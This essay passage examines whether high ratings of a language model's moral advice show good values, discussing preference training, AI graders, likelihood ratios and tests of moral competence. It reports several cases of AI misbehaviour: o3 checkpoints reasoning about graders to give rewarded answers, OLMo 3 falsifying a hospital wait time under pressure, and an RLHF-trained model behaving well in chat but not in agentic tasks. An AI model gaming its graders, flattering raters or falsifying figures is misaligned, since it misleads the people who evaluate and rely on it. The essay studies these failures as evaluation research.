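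If a capable model is told directly what the grader rewards, it may recognize the message as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. Putting the beliefs into documents avoids this problem.

These were intermediate checkpoints, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The tasks were mostly programming, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could reason about graders there but rely on simpler habits of satisfying users in ordinary conversation. Still, the finding adds a new possibility to the approval explanation. A model like the late checkpoint might give comforting advice because it expects the rater to want comfort, and switch to blunt advice if it expected a stricter rater. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to letters, with documents that describe graders of advice as rewarding either candor or comfort.

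### What approval means when a model does the rating

An AI grader's approval is a score, not a feeling of warmth at a kind opening. The score depends on the written principles, how the grader applies them, and any preferences it picked up in its own training, so it need not match anything people like. For example, Lambert cites evidence that models used as judges rate their own answers above those of other models.

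Written principles make the approval explanation easier to judge than a record of raters' choices does. If a rubric awards five points for reassurance and one for candor, people can see what it rewards, criticize it, and change it. But a heading such as "supportiveness" may sound harmless and reveal little about the criteria under it.

Human approval still enters training with an AI grader at several points. People write the constitutions and specifications, presumably describing behavior they would approve of. The grading model has usually had preference training itself, so it can pass on the tastes of earlier raters. Developers also buy human comparisons. Lambert reports that companies see them as a major technical advantage, and that some research recommends sending the hardest cases to people and the rest to a model. He does not expect AI feedback to replace human data completely.

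The approval explanation is less direct for newer models, because people may not have rated the answers the model learned from. It holds only if the AI grader rewarded the same things that participants in blind studies like. The evidence for this is mixed, since the supportive rubrics encouraged agreement but the contest between arguments removed hedging.

Human ratings could still influence which model a developer releases, even if the developer used none in training. Wen and colleagues note that companies use Chatbot Arena rankings to evaluate and advertise their models as well as to train them. Picking the candidate with the most votes is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of answers. Its effect is much weaker than that of training on those votes, but it still favors the candidate people like, whether or not they have good reasons for liking it.

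## How much a high rating says about a model's values

Even if the approval explanation is partly right, and preference training has made a model's advice more appealing than its quality justifies, a high rating can still be evidence that the model has good values. That evidence is weaker the more often a model without good values would earn the same rating.

A model's values here are its tendencies to choose and advise one way rather than another, including when no one is rating it. They are good if they follow what matters morally in a situation, whether or not anyone will approve. This definition doesn't require the model to feel or believe anything.

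### The same score with different training histories

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a high rating if the model has good values, divided by the probability of a high rating if it doesn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model has good values by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after seeing the rating.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In every row, a model with good values gets high ratings 80% of the time, and the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has good values.

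| How the model was trained | Chance of a high rating without good values | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| On raters' approval | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| On popular advice, by imitation | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| On neither | 20% | 4 | 80% |

The score is the same in all three rows, and the advice might be identical too. The rows differ in how surprising that score would be from a model without good values. Similarly, an employer learns less from a good interview answer if the candidate practiced the question with a coach, though that candidate may be just as able.

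The middle row shows that the discount doesn't depend entirely on the approval explanation. If a model learned its appealing manner from advice columns or another assistant's answers, a model without good values could have learned it the same way. Nobody has run the checkpoint experiment, which would show which training stage raised the ratings. Even if it showed that preference training wasn't responsible, the ratings would not be strong evidence about values.

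In the first row, a low rating is more informative than a high one. A model with good values gets a low rating 20% of the time, and an approval-trained model without good values gets one 30% of the time. If the probability that a model has good values starts at 50%, a low rating lowers it to 40%, while a high rating raises it to about 53%.

The choice of letters also matters. Suppose raters dislike the right answer to a certain letter, so a model with good values gets a high rating for its reply only 40% of the time, while a merely pleasing model gets one 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.5, so a high rating lowers the probability that the model has good values from 50% to 33%.

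### More raters of the same kind

A survey of ten thousand people measures a model's popularity more precisely than a survey of two hundred. But the extra precision doesn't help the reader tell apart the two kinds of model in the first row, because both are usually popular.

Once one panel has liked a model's replies, a second panel of similar people will very probably like them too, whatever the model's values are, so the second panel's ratio is close to 1. It would therefore be a mistake to treat ten favorable panels as independent evidence, multiply their ten ratios of 1.14 to get 3.8, and conclude that the model has good values with 79% probability.

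*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines the Condorcet jury theorem, the usual argument for large crowds, as a justification for training AI on many people's moral judgments. If each person is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the crowd grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time on some question, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

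As an example of such a prejudice, Schuster and Kilov describe a society that glorifies youth and thinks it right to endanger the old to protect the young. They assume only that a reasonable person could think this view wrong. That person has no reason to defer to a model trained on the majority's judgments, however large the majority.

Raters are more useful when their tastes differ from those of the people the model learned to please. If a model learned to please people who like gentle advice, its training is less likely to explain approval from people who prefer blunt advice. The sister's employer, or another applicant for her job, would also be a better check on the advice to her brother than another hundred strangers who imagine being him.

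### Judging advice by its origin

One could object that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Answer A included a warning that the man's lie could keep another applicant from getting the job. That reason is no weaker if the model learned to give it by pleasing raters.

The objection is correct against anyone who rejects the advice because of how the model was trained. But the training history is a reason to discount the rating, and the advice can still be judged on its merits. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may or may not be at that temperature, and someone who wants to know has to find out another way. With moral advice, it is often possible to check the reasons against the facts of the case.

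Where advice comes from matters more when a reader can't check the reasons for it and has to take it on trust. Schuster and Kilov point out that we defer to pilots and surgeons because we have good reason to think they know better. They argue that RLHF gives us no such reason on controversial moral questions, because nobody can independently verify the answers. High ratings can't verify them either if they come from the same kind of judgment that trained the model.

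Judging advice on its merits is also harder than it seems. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a 2023 study in which people who read a model's moral advice tended to act on it, though they believed it had not swayed them. The article also warns that advice with a lot of moral justification can seem especially compelling. Readers may therefore be impressed by the number of reasons and mistakenly believe they have checked them.

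### What raters can teach

Raters do notice some of what makes advice good, and a model trained on their choices can learn it. Schuster and Kilov use face recognition to explain how the model might even surpass the raters. People label clear photographs, the system learns the faces, and it can then identify them in photographs too blurred for any person to recognize. A model might likewise learn from easy moral cases, which most people judge well, and then judge hard cases better than they do.

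Schuster and Kilov accept that training on human judgments could produce moral expertise, but they deny that we could know it had done so in the controversial cases. When a model identifies a face in a blurred photograph, somebody can check who was in the picture. Disputed moral questions have no such record, so we can't tell whether the model is applying what it learned to a harder case or facing one its training didn't cover.

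Kilov and colleagues draw an analogy with arithmetic, where a program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In the researchers' two experiments, an average of 72% and 73% of raters, respectively, agreed on which of two moral answers was better, well above chance. That shows raters were responding to something in the answers, but it doesn't show that their judgments were right, because people who share a mistake also agree.

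If raters recognize good advice, we have reason to expect better advice from a model trained on their choices, even before anyone rates it. A high rating afterwards adds little. Suppose that learning about the training raises someone's confidence that a model gives good advice from 50% to 65%. A high rating with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 then raises it only to 68%. Treating the rating as independent confirmation would count the raters' good judgment twice, because it was already the reason to expect the training to work.

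### People learn from approval too

A model trained on human approval can still have good values. Parents also teach children through approval, praising them for sharing and scolding them for lying long before the children can explain what is wrong with a lie. People don't usually conclude that an adult's honesty is fake because it began with a wish to please. Anyone who says that approval training rules out good values in a model has to explain why it doesn't rule them out in people.

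The comparison with raising a child fails because the approval responds to different things. A child who lies to a friend hears about it from the friend and may lose the friendship. Someone rating a model's advice never meets the people it concerns. Parents also approve or disapprove of what a child does, whereas standard preference training mostly judges written replies to short requests, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*.

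Children can also grow up to reject what they were taught, as when someone raised to despise a neighboring group gives up that prejudice despite their family's disapproval. This is part of why we credit adults with values of their own. A model could in theory do something similar by applying a principle it learned in easy cases to reject a verdict its raters preferred, but training that rewards the preferred verdict discourages this.

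We also discount approval when we judge people who gain from being liked. A salesman who works on commission may be kind, but his charm toward customers is poor evidence of that. We would learn more from how he treats a customer who has already paid. Discounting a model's ratings for the same reason holds it to the same standard as a person.

### Good advice without moral competence

A high rating might be evidence that the advice is good, that the model can reason about ethics, or that the model will act on what it recommends. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, someone can copy good advice from a columnist without understanding it.

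A 2026 paper in Nature by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes their central worry, the "facsimile problem", as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Ratings of single answers are vulnerable to this problem because a model that imitates moral reasoning well can produce the same text as one that is morally competent.

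The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that the phrase "moral expertise" presumes "a capacity that we don't have tests for". The paper proposes tests in which researchers write cases that no model has seen, including some where the familiar answer is wrong, and then vary one detail at a time. For example, a model should change its verdict on a lie to a spouse if it learns that the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it learns that the lie was told on a Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

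Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, they conclude that three leading models can identify much more of what matters in a moral dilemma than their usual answers show. They reexamined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain. The models had scored between 68% and 72% on a sample of 100 cases when they wrote ordinary analyses. When Zhu and Lazar asked them to write their own lists instead, these covered between 84% and 89% of what was in the philosophers' lists.

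This is better evidence of competence than popularity is, because it doesn't depend on whether people liked the lists. But a language model judged the matches, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. Either small models also know most of what matters, as Zhu and Lazar think, or the points on such a list are fairly easy to cover.

Considerations that only the models listed also outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. The two sides were about level on consequences. About 45% of the models' additions, the largest group, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting steps to take and presenting the dilemma evenly. These additions closely resemble the manner that raters reward, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count them as substantive moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether the models reach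 their judgments for the right reasons.

Bohn (2024) argues in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* that a behavioral test can be enough to show that an AI acts morally. Someone who agrees can still reject ratings as that test, because they cover only written advice to strangers, which is a very small part of a model's behavior.

### From advice to conduct

A model that recognizes the right action may not take it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models, in separate questions, what a person in a given situation should do and what the model would do in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. OLMo 3 consistently said Dana should enter the honest figure, but when put in Dana's place,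 it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of the scenarios that at least sometimes tempted OLMo 3, the model usually chose the option it had judged wrong. Without the bonus or other pressure, it did so in 10%. Part of the gap between its judgments and its choices therefore has nothing to do with temptation, and may arise because the model reasoned before judging but had to choose by answering with a single letter. The difference between 19% and 10% is barely distinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities shows it more clearly.

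Post-training determined whether pressure had this effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model and Tülu 3 start from the same pretrained weights. Over 586 scenarios, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by 0.1 points in Tülu 3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tülu 3 also had no detectable gap after supervised fine-tuning, so the difference arose early in its post-training.

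Preference training had a smaller effect, even without pressure. DPO made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 lean further toward the improper but advantageous option when acting than when judging, by 1.1 and 1.7 points. These shifts on multiple-choice questions are small, but they occurred at the training stage meant to make answers more acceptable to raters.

The gap may be wider when a model works as an agent, with tools and a long task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to short descriptions of a situation are poor evidence of what an agent would do in it. A description points out the moral issue and often lists the options, while an agent has to find the issue among emails and files and act through many small steps. As preliminary evidence, they cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. A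 model like that could get excellent ratings for its advice.

People have the same failing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that in both groups, the values they endorsed only weakly matched the choices they made. So an occasional lapse doesn't prove that a model lacks moral competence, any more than it does for a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the error of holding models to standards that people would not meet either, which is the opposite of overpraising them. But someone deciding whether to give a model access to a company's accounts needs to know how often it lapses, whatever the lapses imply about its competence.

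### Evidence that approval training affects less

A useful test of a model's values is one that a model would often fail if it merely pleased people. Four possible tests follow from the argument so far, and each has a different weakness.

Ethicists can check whether a reply overlooks someone affected, states something false or reaches a verdict that its reasons don't support. If, for illustration, a competent model passes this check 70% of the time and a model that merely pleases people passes 30% of the time, someone who thought the two equally likely should be 70% confident after a pass that the model is competent. The ethicists should do more than mark whether they agree with the verdict because, as Schuster and Kilov note, moral philosophers disagree widely and there is no agreed way to tell which of them are right.

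Checklist scores also depend on how the criteria are written. Zhu and Lazar had language models review the MoReBench criteria, and the models rewrote 44% of them for being too specific, for instance because they required a particular line of argument. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71% to 89%. A low score can therefore result from overly specific criteria, and a generous rewrite can make almost any model look competent.

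Approval training discourages advice that people dislike at first and endorse later, so a model that still gives such advice has some tendency that the training didn't reward. Suppose a model with good values gives it in response to 30% of the letters that call for it, and a model that has only learned to please does so for 5%. Each instance then has a likelihood ratio of 6, so a single one raises the probability that the model has good values from 50% to about 86%.

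Researchers would have to record the first rating, then ask for another months later, when the advice seeker knows more about how things turned out. People who followed painful advice may persuade themselves it was worth it, so the researchers should also ask people who ignored the advice. They should also ask the other people the decision affected.

**Consistency across both sides of a dispute.** The brother asks whether he may refuse to give the false reference, and in a separate conversation the sister asks whether he owes it to her. A model that tells him he may refuse and tells her that family should come first has agreed with both of them. Each might rate their own reply highly, and a rater who saw only one reply couldn't notice the inconsistency.

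This is a more demanding test than changing the layout of a question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the apparent moral preferences of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Sensitivity to layout is now easy to hide. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four well-chosen examples in a newer model's prompt, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 2.1%.

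The same examples reduced how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story, from 45.3% to 26.8%. But the model also called more clear cases irresolvable (32 of 587, up from 5) and accepted the user's framing far more often. A model can avoid contradicting itself by not giving verdicts, so a side-swap test should include quarrels where one person is plainly wrong.

**Conduct in tasks.** A tester can have the brother ask a model with access to his email to write and send the reference, instead of asking for advice about it. The tester then checks whether the message contains the lie, which doesn't depend on anyone liking the message. The tester can also ask the same model in another conversation whether such a message would be wrong, to see whether it acts against its own judgment, as in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment.

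Even a model that acts on its moral judgments may not have good values, because those judgments may be bad. Reblitz-Richardson found that when OLMo 3 reasoned about the stakes before acting, it followed the written rule more closely, even in scenarios where doing so harmed someone who wasn't there. Results from one setup also may not carry over to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that outside companies can connect a model to software that its developer never tested, so a company that wants a model to handle its email should test the model in its own email system.
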